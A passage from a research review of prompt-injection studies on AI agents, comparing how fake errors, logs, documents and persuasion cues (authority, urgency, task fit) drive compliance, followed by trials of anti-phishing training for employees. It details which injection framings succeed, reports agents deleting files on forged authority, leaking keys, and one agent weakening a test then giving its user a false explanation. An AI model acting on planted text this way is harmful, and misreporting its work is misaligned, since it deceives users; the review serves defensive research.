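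Only one change in the first round produced a message that worked on all four models. It put the instruction in the middle, between the explanation of the error and another ordinary sentence. Patel and Pai conclude that position is the main factor in compliance. But Gemini and GLM-5.1 had already obeyed the original message, so the change made a difference only for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-Coder. It also gave the agent another reason to comply, regardless of the instruction's position, because according to the new last sentence, the system would try to recover by itself once the agent had taken the step.

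Guo and colleagues found that instructions planted in the middle of a file worked no better in their coding tasks, succeeding 11.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% at the start and 13.0% at the end. The two results can both be right, since a file is much longer than an error message, but the middle clearly doesn't always have an advantage.

Signs of authority had mixed effects. Adding a reference number and a timestamp made Qwen3-Coder comply but made Gemini stop complying. Urgent wording did not persuade any model that had refused the original message, and it also made Gemini stop complying. Patel and Pai report diminishing returns from stronger versions of both. These results don't fit well with the idea that agents obey error messages because they seem authoritative. The idea could still hold if an error message already seems so authoritative that a reference number adds nothing, as van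 der Heijden and Allodi suggested for emails that imitated a bank.

Changing the reported fault made at least as much difference as any of this. When the error reported a failed compliance check instead of an expired login, three of the four models reversed their behavior, although the instruction was the same. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-Coder started to comply, and GLM-5.1 stopped. Results from one error message are therefore weak evidence about error messages in general.

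### How a better comparison changed a similar result

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, shows how much a conclusion can depend on what the researcher compares. The paper's three studies tested whether Claude Opus 5 would accept false claims, and involved no planted instructions or error messages. In each conversation, the model had to give an item's assigned colour code or abstain, and Bronder planted a code that was usually wrong.

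In the first study, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when that code came from a tool result, and in none of the 22 usable trials when it came from an earlier statement by the assistant. In a preregistered repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24 (p = 0.0047). These results alone don't establish that a tool result carries more authority than plain text.

But the assistant's statement had worked no better than omitting the claim. The user had asked the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result supplied one. In the third study, Bronder announced two records in advance, told the model to inspect both, and put them in the same final message, one as a tool result and the other as plain text. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did.

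The user's instruction to consult the record was therefore enough for the model to accept a claim in it, even when the claim didn't arrive as a tool result. Both rates were so close to 100% that the study can't rule out an advantage for tool results in other settings. Bronder also points out that the model had no evidence that the record was false, so following it may have been a competent way to do the task.

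One version of the first study added ten fields to the tool result, including one that marked the record as unchecked. The model still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, the model gave the right answer in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. The study doesn't show which field caused this drop, but the label didn't help the model tell true records from false ones.

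Access to an independent check made a much larger difference. In a separate run, the model could look up the assignment with a reliable tool, and it did so in all 144 conversations. It gave no wrong answers in the 96 conversations with a false code. The prompts differed from those in the other studies, though, and a coding agent rarely has a check that takes no extra work and is always right.

The ordinary messages in VATS resemble the assistant's statement in Bronder's first study. The search had succeeded, so nothing the user wanted depended on the note. A fairer test would use a successful result in which the planted step also seemed necessary, for example to get the remaining results. If agents obeyed that message as often as they obeyed the error, the error format itself would not be making them more likely to obey.

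### The same words in a document, a log and a live error

In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more strictly. Their agent had to repair a failing test in a small to-do list application, and the attacker controlled the server that the test called. The attacker planted instructions to collect information about local accounts, send out an API key (a secret that gives access to a service) or loosen the permissions on a folder.

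For each of these actions, the researchers tested identical text in three places: a document about debugging, a log of the current failure, and the server's reply when the agent's own request failed. They told the agent to inspect the relevant material, so it read the text in every trial. Each success rate below covers 45 trials.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
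| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Reply to the agent's failed request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

This is much better evidence than VATS that an error can carry extra weight. Role confusion doesn't easily explain the result, because the words were identical and the role label presumably was too. A model that judged the speaker by the style of the text should have treated all three alike.

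The log result complicates the case for implicit authority. The log also contained the failure that the agent was trying to fix, yet the text was far less effective there than in the live reply, so much of the difference must come from something other than looking like an error. A plausible explanation, from the third view, is that an agent has to deal with the reply to its own request before it can finish, but can read a log and continue without acting on it.

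The experiment is still biased towards the live reply in two ways. Fu and colleagues word their messages as test-software diagnostics that name a single valid next step. Such text belongs in the reply to a failed test and looks out of place in a document, so the same words were less believable there. The server could also resend the text each time the agent repeated the test, so agents may have read it more often in the live condition.

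Guo and colleagues found the opposite for documents when the planted text was an ordinary instruction. They put the same text in different files of a coding project and did not test error messages. GPT-5.4 followed an instruction to list every file on the system 86% of the time when it was in the README (the file that introduces a project), 61% in a to-do file, 30% in data files and 19% in code files. The user had told the agent to skim the documentation before starting, which probably gave the README extra weight.

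Fake diagnostics were therefore least effective in documents, while general instructions were most effective there. The simplest explanation is that agents act on text when it appears where they expect that kind of text and they have a use for it. A live error meets both conditions during a repair. The explanation also fits Xu and Wu's finding that honest errors changed agents' behavior only when the agents couldn't see the problem for themselves.

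Two other studies suggest the same conclusion. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 16 kinds of content. Attacks through log files succeeded only 2.4% of the time, among the lowest rates in the study. Attacks through skills, which are reusable instructions for agents, succeeded 14–16% of the time. The agent fetched the logs with a reading tool and had not caused the failures they recorded. The study used only one model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

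*ASPI* (2026) found that planted text was much more effective as the answer to a question the agent had asked than in other tool output. This could mean agents give more weight to replies they have requested. But the agent had asked the user, so it may also have taken the answer for the user's own words, as the second view would predict.

### Planted text in real logs and test failures

Genuine errors often quote text from strangers, so an attacker doesn't always have to fake one. Mikhalev (2026) tested this in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, using a web page that was supposed to shorten long delivery notes. When the page failed, the testing program Cypress printed the customer's whole note in its failure message. The note contained instructions for the AI agent that summarised failed tests, including a request to leave this failure out of the summary.

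Mikhalev tested three open models. One acted on the note in 156 of 165 summaries, while the others did so in 12 and 9. Restrictions outside the models blocked every attempt. All three models read the same kind of error, so the error format alone can't explain why one acted on the note so much more often. Mikhalev did not test the note outside an error message, so the result doesn't show whether placing it in one made it more effective.

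In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs, the records that online services keep of their activity. When eight models could apply fixes, the rate at which they ran the command ranged from 0% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models not to apply fixes reduced the rate to zero for most of them, though Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials. Most models evidently followed commands in the logs only when fixing problems was part of their task.

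Surrounding log entries also made the attacks harder for security filters to detect. Microsoft's filter detected 1 of the 32 attacks in the logs and Google's detected none, although filters caught the same text when it stood alone.

### Why finished products gave conflicting results

Patel and Pai also tried their error messages on two finished products, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.5. Neither product complied in any test, and both flagged the instruction as an attempt to steal data.

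The researchers give two reasons. First, the products had additional safeguards, including instruction files in the project and a requirement that the user approve some commands. Second, the products had their own search tools, so when the attacker's search tool failed, the agent could use those and did not need to recover from the error. The researchers did not test these reasons separately, and they warn that the agents might have complied without their own search tools.

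The second reason supports the third view, since the same error lost its influence once a spare search tool gave the agent another way to finish. If errors had authority of their own, the spare tool shouldn't have made a difference.

Fu and colleagues got very different results when they tested finished products. Their attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% of the time on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These agents had to repair a failing test, so they could not easily avoid the server that returned the planted text, and they were allowed to run commands without asking for approval. Both differences match the reasons Patel and Pai gave, but the models were different too, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

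A success rate of zero can also depend on the wording. Codex and Claude Code refused every request to loosen a folder's permissions when the text contained the exact command. When Fu and colleagues asked for the same change in more general language, Codex complied 46.7% of the time and Claude Code 40%.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that products resist many attacks. The researchers took 456 attacks that had worked on a simple research agent when planted in places such as files and terminal output, and repeated them on Claude Code or Codex with the same models. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. This drop overstates how much protection the products add, because the researchers had selected attacks that succeeded once, and some would probably have failed on a second attempt with the research agent too.

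Newer models may also be more resistant. In Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, planted instructions succeeded 0.6% of the time on GPT-5.6 and never on Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 67% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That study used no live errors, and Fu and colleagues tested none of the three resistant models. Repeating the comparison of documents, logs and live replies on those three models would show whether they still follow instructions in live errors more often than in other text.

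Fu and colleagues also tested whether a warning in the system prompt would help. A general warning that tool output might contain unsafe instructions left the attack success rate at 94.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66% for GPT-5.4-mini. This agrees with Tenet's report that agents ran the planted command despite such warnings. A detailed policy against specific actions reduced the rates to 6% and 11.3%, but it also stopped the agents from doing some legitimate work. Under this policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 60.7% of harmless requests that arrived through the same failing test, and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%.

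## Do authority and urgency in tool output win compliance?

In a small test using the VATS error messages, extra signs of authority had mixed effects, and no model that had refused the original message complied when urgency was added. Larger studies have put cues used to defraud people into web pages, emails, stored notes and code repositories. Most of these studies tested agents other than coding agents, and only a few compared the same request with and without a cue.

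### How authority and urgency compare with other cues

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether persuasive text can redirect agents working on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each agent received an ordinary task, such as finding the details of a calendar event, and encountered planted text in a field that the site's users can edit. The text urged the agent to click a button or link to an outside site, and any click counted as a successful attack. The researchers combined seven persuasion principles (Cialdini's six and unity) with five techniques for manipulating models, such as imitating a model's reasoning. They used each of the 35 combinations in 18 tasks and ran all 630 attacks on six models.

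The attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%). DeepSeek-R1 was the most vulnerable model at 43%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (30%), GPT-OSS-120B (27%), Claude Sonnet 3.7 (20%), Llama 4 Maverick (17%) and GPT-5 (13%). Llama's low rate may be due more to limited ability than to resistance to the attacks, since it completed only 22% of its tasks without an attack.

Each principle appeared in 540 runs, which gives these rates:

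| Principle | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 25% |
| Authority | 130 | 24% |
| Scarcity | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | 113 | 21% |
| Unity | 99 | 18% |

Authority and scarcity did slightly worse than average. But the benchmark has no version without persuasion, so these figures can't show whether any principle made agents more likely to click. The principles are also hard to isolate. The published authority text imitates an official policy notice, but it also tells the agent that it must accept some terms to view the page. An agent might click because of the official tone or to get to the page.

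Whether an attack used a button or a link mattered more than which persuasion principle it used. In 35 matched pairs of attacks on the Gmail copy, three models followed buttons in 46–66% of cases and links in 6–9%.

Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents that handle email in *AgentPhishing*. They had a model repeatedly revise instructions for writing phishing emails, and kept each revision that fooled the target agent more. Their rules excluded fake system notices and orders to ignore earlier instructions, so the emails had to rely on social engineering. Across 180 evaluations, the six agents missed 51 phishing emails (they did not report, archive, ignore or unsubscribe from them) and complied with 21.

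Another model then labelled the persuasion principles in each email, counting urgency as a form of scarcity. The researchers measured how each principle went together with failure using φ (phi), a correlation between two yes-or-no facts. Suppose that *a* emails used a cue and fooled the agent, *b* used the cue and failed, *c* fooled the agent without the cue, and *d* did neither. Then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

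The result is 1 if the cue and the failure always occur together, −1 if one occurs exactly when the other doesn't, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Agents missed fewer of the emails that used authority or urgency (φ = −0.15 and −0.20 for missed detection). Urgency also correlated negatively with compliance (−0.15). The most successful emails used commitment, usually by presenting the request as the next step in existing work (0.24 for missed detection and 0.14 for compliance). In one, a supposed colleague on a data migration asked for an access token to finish the setup.

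All these correlations are weak. Even the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in detection, and the one for authority would be barely significant (p = 0.04) if the 180 evaluations were independent.

The pooled data also don't show that the cues caused the outcomes, as Tan and colleagues warn. The emails came from instructions tuned to different agents, and those agents differed greatly in skill. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email, including those tuned to other agents, while Qwen3.7-Plus missed every email tuned to it. If the emails aimed at Claude contained more urgency, the pooled data would link urgency to detection even if urgency had no effect on any agent. This could have happened, since in the paper's printed examples both emails aimed at Claude score high on urgency, while the one that fooled Kimi K2.5 scores highest on commitment.

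A follow-up experiment gives better evidence because the researchers changed the cues deliberately. They took a general set of attack instructions, removed the commitment framing, and tried authority and urgency in its place.

| Attack emails | Gemini 3.5 Flash: detected / complied | GPT-5.4: detected / complied |
|---|---|---|
| With commitment | 67% / 8% | 25% / 17% |
| Without commitment | 92% / 8% | 58% / 0% |
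| With authority and urgency instead | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The percentages seem to come from batches of 12 phishing emails, so some of these differences are only one or two emails. GPT-5.4's rise in detection from 3 of 12 to 12 of 12 is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the emails lost the commitment cue and gained two others at the same time. Compliance started too low to show much.

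### What attackers tried in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of attacks, which comes from a public contest where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to take harmful actions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. This rate counts as failures all trial runs that participants never submitted for judging, which could make it too low. On the other hand, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack.

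Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%), compared with 4.8% for Kimi K2. They succeeded much less often against the Claude models, at 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Coding agents were less vulnerable (2.5%) than agents that used a graphical interface (3.1%) or other tools (4.8%). The researchers suggest this is because their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training.

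They then used models to sort the attempts by strategy, with an average of four strategies per attempt.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the model's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Promising rewards or threatening punishment | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Faking an error and a recovery procedure | 14,279 | 3.7% |
| Imitating a system message | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Arguing that the action is justified | 138,511 | 3.5% |
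| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Claiming urgency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Saying the user's goal requires the action | 41,416 | 3.1% |
| Appealing to emotion | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Attacks that claimed authority or urgency succeeded about as often as the average attempt. Such claims were common in both successful and unsuccessful attacks. Participants chose their own strategies, so even the larger gaps in the table may reflect who used a strategy and against which model, rather than how well it worked.

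The organisers deliberately chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing, so every attack had some degree of task fit. The contest therefore can't show what would have happened without it, and the 3.1% for saying that the user's goal requires the action is not good evidence that task fit is unimportant.

One successful coding attack combined the strategies. Text planted in a project's documentation was disguised as a task for contributors. It gave a technical reason for weakening a test and included a fake system reminder that the user had approved such changes. The agent weakened the test and told the user that this made it more stable. False explanations like this were common among successful attacks, partly because some scenarios required them. The explanation an agent gives its user doesn't show what persuaded the agent.

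The most reusable attack used text saying that the model was inside a simulation with a control panel. Close variants worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is a claim to authority over the model's own rules, so it has little in common with a phishing email that appears to come from a manager.

### Experiments that changed the wording

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied how tool output presented the same planted request. GPT-4o-mini complied with a plain request in 5 of 20 scenarios. It complied in 12 with an authority version, which looked like an official override or an important system update (p = 0.054), and in 15 when the request was presented as required by the agent's current mode. Rashidi compared the other framings only with the authority version and reports no significant differences. Rashidi did not test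 the gap between 15 and 5, but it is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied with the authority version, partly because it called fewer tools and so often didn't see the text.

An urgent request can also work because it is clear. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks meant to make an assistant store a memory of the attacker's choosing. Urgent wording succeeded 94.2% of the time on Kimi K2.6 and 97.5% on GPT-5.4, but a plain request to save the memory did about as well (95.8% and 97.5%). On Claude Haiku 4.5, the urgent version did worse than the plain one (14.2% against 24.2%). Vague notes almost never worked on any of the three models. Urgency had little room to improve on the plain request on Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, but the comparison shows why an urgent message's high success rate is weak evidence that urgency caused it.

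Claims of authority made some models much more likely to delete files in Leong's tests. The agent had two stored records, one with an instruction to delete a directory and one with an instruction to preserve it. Adding an official-looking header to the deletion record raised the share of trials with a deletion from 0% to 100% on GPT-4.1-mini, from 36% to 100% on GPT-5.1 and from 62% to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude models deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials with forged authority.

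In another of Leong's tests, the user asked for a deletion but the system prompt allowed only reading. A record claiming that the agent had temporary extra permissions led GPT-4.1-mini to delete in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. When a record of the same length gave a practical reason for the deletion instead, none of the models deleted in any trial.

In both tests, the claim of authority helped to overcome an obstacle to the deletion. A coding agent that already has permission to run commands may face no such obstacle. When Leong removed the competing record and nothing prohibited deletion, a colleague's casual request worked better than a forged official notice on six of ten models. Those six obeyed the notice in at most 40 of 150 trials and the casual request in at least 71. The colleague also gave a plausible reason, that the directory held old scratch files, so the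 two messages differed in more than authority.

The evidence for urgency alone is weaker. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) added urgent phrases to harmful user requests and found more violations on three Qwen3 models than with matched neutral phrases, but the uncertainty was substantial. The phrases also came from the user, not from a tool.

Laddha and colleagues describe a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a planted note changed 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. More authoritative wording changed more answers. However, the study measured models' answers, not their actions.

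### Fit with the task

Korgul and colleagues also tested whether an attack works better when it mentions what the agent is doing. They changed at most a fifth of the planted text, for example by replacing a general reference to "the content" with a reference to the event the user had asked about. In 210 runs of each task, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food delivery task. The persuasion principles stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that tailoring the text to the agent's task raises compliance.

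The effect varied between models. GPT-5 clicked in 1 of 35 runs with the original calendar text and 2 of 35 with the tailored text, and never clicked in the delivery task. The researchers call the calendar and delivery tasks the two most vulnerable, but the original texts succeeded in only 3% and 7% of runs, compared with the benchmark's average of 25%. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

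*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for false steps planted in a web agent's plan. In attacks on private data, steps unrelated to the user's task never worked, steps on the same theme worked 35.6% of the time, and steps that led naturally from the task to the attacker's goal worked 53.3%. An attacker who can alter an agent's plan has much more power than one who can only write a web page or an error report.

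The evidence from agents that run code is less direct. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) planted instructions in the rule files that coding editors read for guidance on a project. The context around a planted instruction affected whether the editor obeyed it, while what the developer typed made little difference. Editors are supposed to follow their rule files, though, so they may treat error reports differently.

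*Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) found that agents obeyed a planted instruction more often, by 8.1 points on average, when it appeared as a block of code instead of prose. The researchers think this is because the user's task already involved running code. An exact command is also easier to carry out than a description, which could explain the gain even if the user's task made no difference.

*MetaPI* (2026) gives examples of successful attacks disguised as platform requirements, necessary cleanup or corrections to outdated records. Each disguise gives the agent a reason to see the planted text as part of its job, but the paper does not measure how often each one works.

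An embedded instruction can be more effective when it fits the agent's task, but it doesn't always have to fit. In *No More, No Less* (2026), capable agents working at a command line completed their tasks and also carried out irrelevant instructions they found along the way.

Research on people found a similar pattern. Emails that fitted the reader's normal work, such as the fake Jira notification, were among the most convincing. The evidence from agents is better in one respect, because Korgul and colleagues changed the fit of a text while leaving most of it unchanged, whereas the phishing studies mostly compared different emails. But it covers fewer situations, and the similarity doesn't show that agents and people comply for the same reason. An agent may follow a relevant instruction because it seems useful for the user's request, not out of habit.

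### Trained resistance or weak cues?

Authority and urgency may work poorly on newer models because developers have trained those models to recognise crude pressure. Alternatively, these cues may never have had much effect, and models may have complied because the instructions seemed plausible.

Two results suggest that the cues have had a sizable effect on at least some models. In Leong's tests on older models, an official-looking header made an enormous difference. Adding authority and urgency to emails that no longer used commitment also raised GPT-5.4's detection from 58% to 100%, although with 12 emails in each batch the evidence is modest (p = 0.04).

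Trained resistance fits these results better. All six agents that Tan and colleagues first tested caught every phishing email in a sample from public collections, many of them from the 2000s. Models have had many chances to learn what such emails look like. Leong's standard forged notice never made GPT-5.5 delete anything, but versions without its telltale keywords succeeded 80–100% of the time.

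But this resistance is narrow. In a different set-up, GPT-5.5 obeyed a forged claim of authority in all 150 trials. Claims of authority can also be subtle. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) compared professional emails that differed only in one clause asserting authority, and a standard detector could barely tell them apart (AUROC 0.59).

More overt attacks don't always backfire either. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model playing a scammer tried to talk agents into sending money or revealing private information. Adding explicit orders to ignore safety rules reduced the scammer's success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, but raised it from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 and from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to these orders even though it had caught every email that used authority and urgency in the phishing test.

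Two comparisons test safety training more directly, with opposite results. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, against simulated scammers, and the attack success rate on separate test tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The scammers mixed authority, urgency and other tactics, so the result doesn't show which of them the model learned to resist. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, safety training made a model more likely to send emails when the user had only authorised it to read them.

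The most likely explanation is that pressure can influence models, but some newer models have learned to treat familiar forms of pressure as a warning, and plausible text gets around this defence.

A single cue can also add both pressure and plausibility. *The Long Con on the Web* includes a payment page with a false settlement deadline that an agent can't check. The deadline conveys urgency, but it is also a normal part of processing payments. An attack like this could succeed because it sounds urgent, because it fits the task, or both.

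### How strong the evidence is for each cue

The table ranks the cues by the quality of the evidence that they affect an agent's behavior, not by the size of the effect.

| Cue | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the task | Causal, from more than one experiment | Raises compliance, mainly in web agents using older models |
| Authority | Causal, but mixed | Large increases on some older models, little or none on several newer ones |
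| Urgency | Causal, but thin | No clear gain over a plain request |
| Continuing existing work | Correlation and a small experiment | Makes phishing emails harder for agents to detect |
| Liking | Correlation | More missed emails, but no link with compliance |
| Rewards, threats and emotional appeals | Correlation | Rewards and threats did slightly better than average, emotional appeals worse |
| Social proof, reciprocity and unity | None against a neutral version | Social proof did best among the principles in TRAP |

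The ranking covers only cues in content that an agent reads while working. Social proof, reciprocity and unity did raise compliance in Meincke and colleagues' tests, where the user supplied them.

The most useful missing experiment on coding agents would extend the proposed comparison of relevant and unrelated failures by testing each error report with and without an authority or urgency cue. If agents comply mainly because an instruction is plausible, changing the failure should affect compliance much more than adding the cue. The experiment would also show whether the cue increases compliance only when the proposed fix is otherwise unconvincing.

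## What anti-phishing training changes in people

Some newer models seem to treat familiar kinds of pressure as a warning, and employers try to teach their staff to do the same, mostly through two methods. Annual awareness courses cover phishing along with other security topics. In embedded training, the employer sends fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake. Neither method has done much to stop people clicking in large workplace trials. Most of these trials recorded only how people responded to fake phishing, so they can't show whether employees got better at spotting it or became suspicious of all email.

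### The hospital trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, which had randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups. Each month, every employee received one of ten fake emails. Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw an ordinary "page not found" error. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either generic or about the email they had just fallen for, and either static text or an interactive exercise.

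Averaged over the ten emails, the click rate was 13.8% in the control group and 11.9–12.2% in the four training groups. The 1.7-point gap is very unlikely to be chance (odds ratio 0.905, 95% interval 0.863 to 0.950), but it is small compared with the differences between emails. A fake notice about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. The training groups did no better than the control group on the vacation email.

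In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a phishing email, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Many people who avoided one email therefore fell for a later one. Embedded training had taught them nothing before they clicked, because it is shown only to people who click.

The annual course made no visible difference either. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison would not show a benefit that lasted for years, but Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people forgot what they had learned within about five months.

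### Employees who finished the training

Employees completed only 24% of sessions on the training pages, and over half of all sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who left one unfinished (odds ratio 0.809).

This may be a selection effect. The hospital assigned the type of training at random, but employees decided whether to finish it. Conscientious people may be more likely to finish an exercise and to examine the next email carefully. Such people would click less often even if the exercise had taught them nothing.

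Ho and colleagues think the interactive exercise probably taught employees something, because those who finished static training did no better than those who didn't. If finishing were only a sign of a careful person, both kinds of training should have shown a benefit. But finishing took more effort in the interactive groups, where employees had to answer every question, than in the static groups, where they only had to press a button at the bottom of the page. Employees completed 16–24% of interactive sessions and 24–33% of static ones, so finishing an interactive session may have been a better sign of a careful person.

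Comparing the randomly assigned groups can't show whether finishing an interactive session makes people less likely to click. The interactive and static groups had almost identical average click rates (12.0% and 12.1%), but so few people finished an interactive session that even a real 19% benefit would barely have changed the average. A better test would randomly choose some employees and make sure they finished a session.

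### Optional and compulsory training

An earlier trial suggested that embedded training could do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun studied more than 14,000 employees of one company, each of whom received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. This half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

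The researchers used a questionnaire to look for an explanation. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. This belief could have made them less careful, but the trial didn't test that.

Employees could ignore the training in both trials, so compulsory training might have worked better. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. About 12,000 employees took a video course with a quiz, and half of them also did interactive exercises. A control group of 462 took no course. Within three months, each employee received one simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on how many people clicked (p = 0.450) or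 reported the email (p = 0.417). How hard the email was to spot mattered more, with click rates of 7% for easy emails and 15% for hard ones.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. With a click rate of around 10%, chance alone could easily move the rate in a control group of 462 by two or three percentage points. So the trial could have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's, though it would probably have detected a large one.

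### Reminders and lessons

Members of the hospital's control group got no lesson and never found out that they had clicked on a test. The small benefit in the training groups could therefore have come from being reminded that phishing exists, rather than from the lesson.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that separated the effect of the lesson from the effect of the reminder. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees of a Swiss company received three simulated phishing emails, each with a link to a fake login page. Some of those who entered their details went straight to a training page. Others got an email the next morning saying that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. The table covers employees who failed at least one test.

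| Response to a failed test | Clicked on two emails | Clicked on all three | Entered details twice | Entered details three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 31.5% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email was significantly better than the training page at preventing further clicks, and the two did not differ significantly in how often people entered their details. The training page did better than doing nothing only in reducing how often people entered their details. Most of that difference comes from people who failed all three tests, about 1 in 151 with the page and 10 in 127 without it.

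Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people of the danger of phishing, not by teaching them. Their interviews with 25 employees support this, since even those who had failed repeatedly said that the training page contained nothing new or useful. But the warning email also threatened compulsory training, and the employee's manager received a copy. The trial shows that people can improve without a lesson, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the threat.

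The company also tried sending the training a day later, when employees might have more time, and offering chocolate to people who reported a simulated email. The delayed training worked about as well as immediate training, and the chocolate had no clear benefit.

Reminders seem to work best when they appear next to the suspicious message. In their earlier trial, Lain and colleagues put a short warning above some of the simulated emails. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, while those who saw the short warning clicked 1,427 times. Those who saw a longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion clicked 1,289 times, which was not significantly better. Both warnings had a far larger effect than any of the training. However, the company put them only on its simulated phishing, so employees could learn that a warning always meant a bad email. A real filter would also flag some genuine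 emails, and employees might then start to ignore the warnings.

### Why some people keep clicking

Employers often judge their anti-phishing programmes by whether the same people keep clicking on simulated phishing emails. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* why this can mislead them. They studied 17 campaigns at an American university, where everyone who clicked saw a training page. People who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not.

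The training may have made people more likely to click, but the difference could also come from people who click on more of everything, perhaps because of their job or limited technical skill, and would keep clicking whatever the page said. Hydari and colleagues used two statistical methods to remove the effect of such lasting differences between people, and estimate that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

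They also conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees, but this doesn't hold across their whole range of estimates for the true effect. Before these adjustments, the gap was 11.6 points. Lasting differences account for about 88% of it if the true effect is 1.4 points, but only 39% if it is 7.1 points. Because everyone who clicked saw a page, the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Lain and colleagues' trial is better evidence of possible harm because they withheld the page from half of the employees.

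Another result suggests that people did not learn to recognise the trick that had fooled them. The researchers recorded whether each email used authority, urgency, a financial appeal, curiosity or a reference to the organisation. They measured the similarity of two emails as the number of these cues found in both divided by the number found in either. An earlier click raised the chance of another by 4.1 points when the next email shared no cues with the one clicked, and by 11.1 points when the cues were identical. If people had learned to spot the trick, the increase should have been smaller when the cues were identical.

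The page's design may matter. An earlier click raised the chance of another by 6.2 points when the page had none of the features the researchers coded, and by only 0.1 points when it appealed to emotion or explained mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious emails. But the university did not randomly assign pages to campaigns, and 17 campaigns are too few to rule out other differences between them.

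People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within 10 seconds. The hospital trial found the reverse for people who finished interactive training. In both studies the employees decided how much to read, so neither result is good evidence of how reading affects clicking.

### Evidence in favour of training

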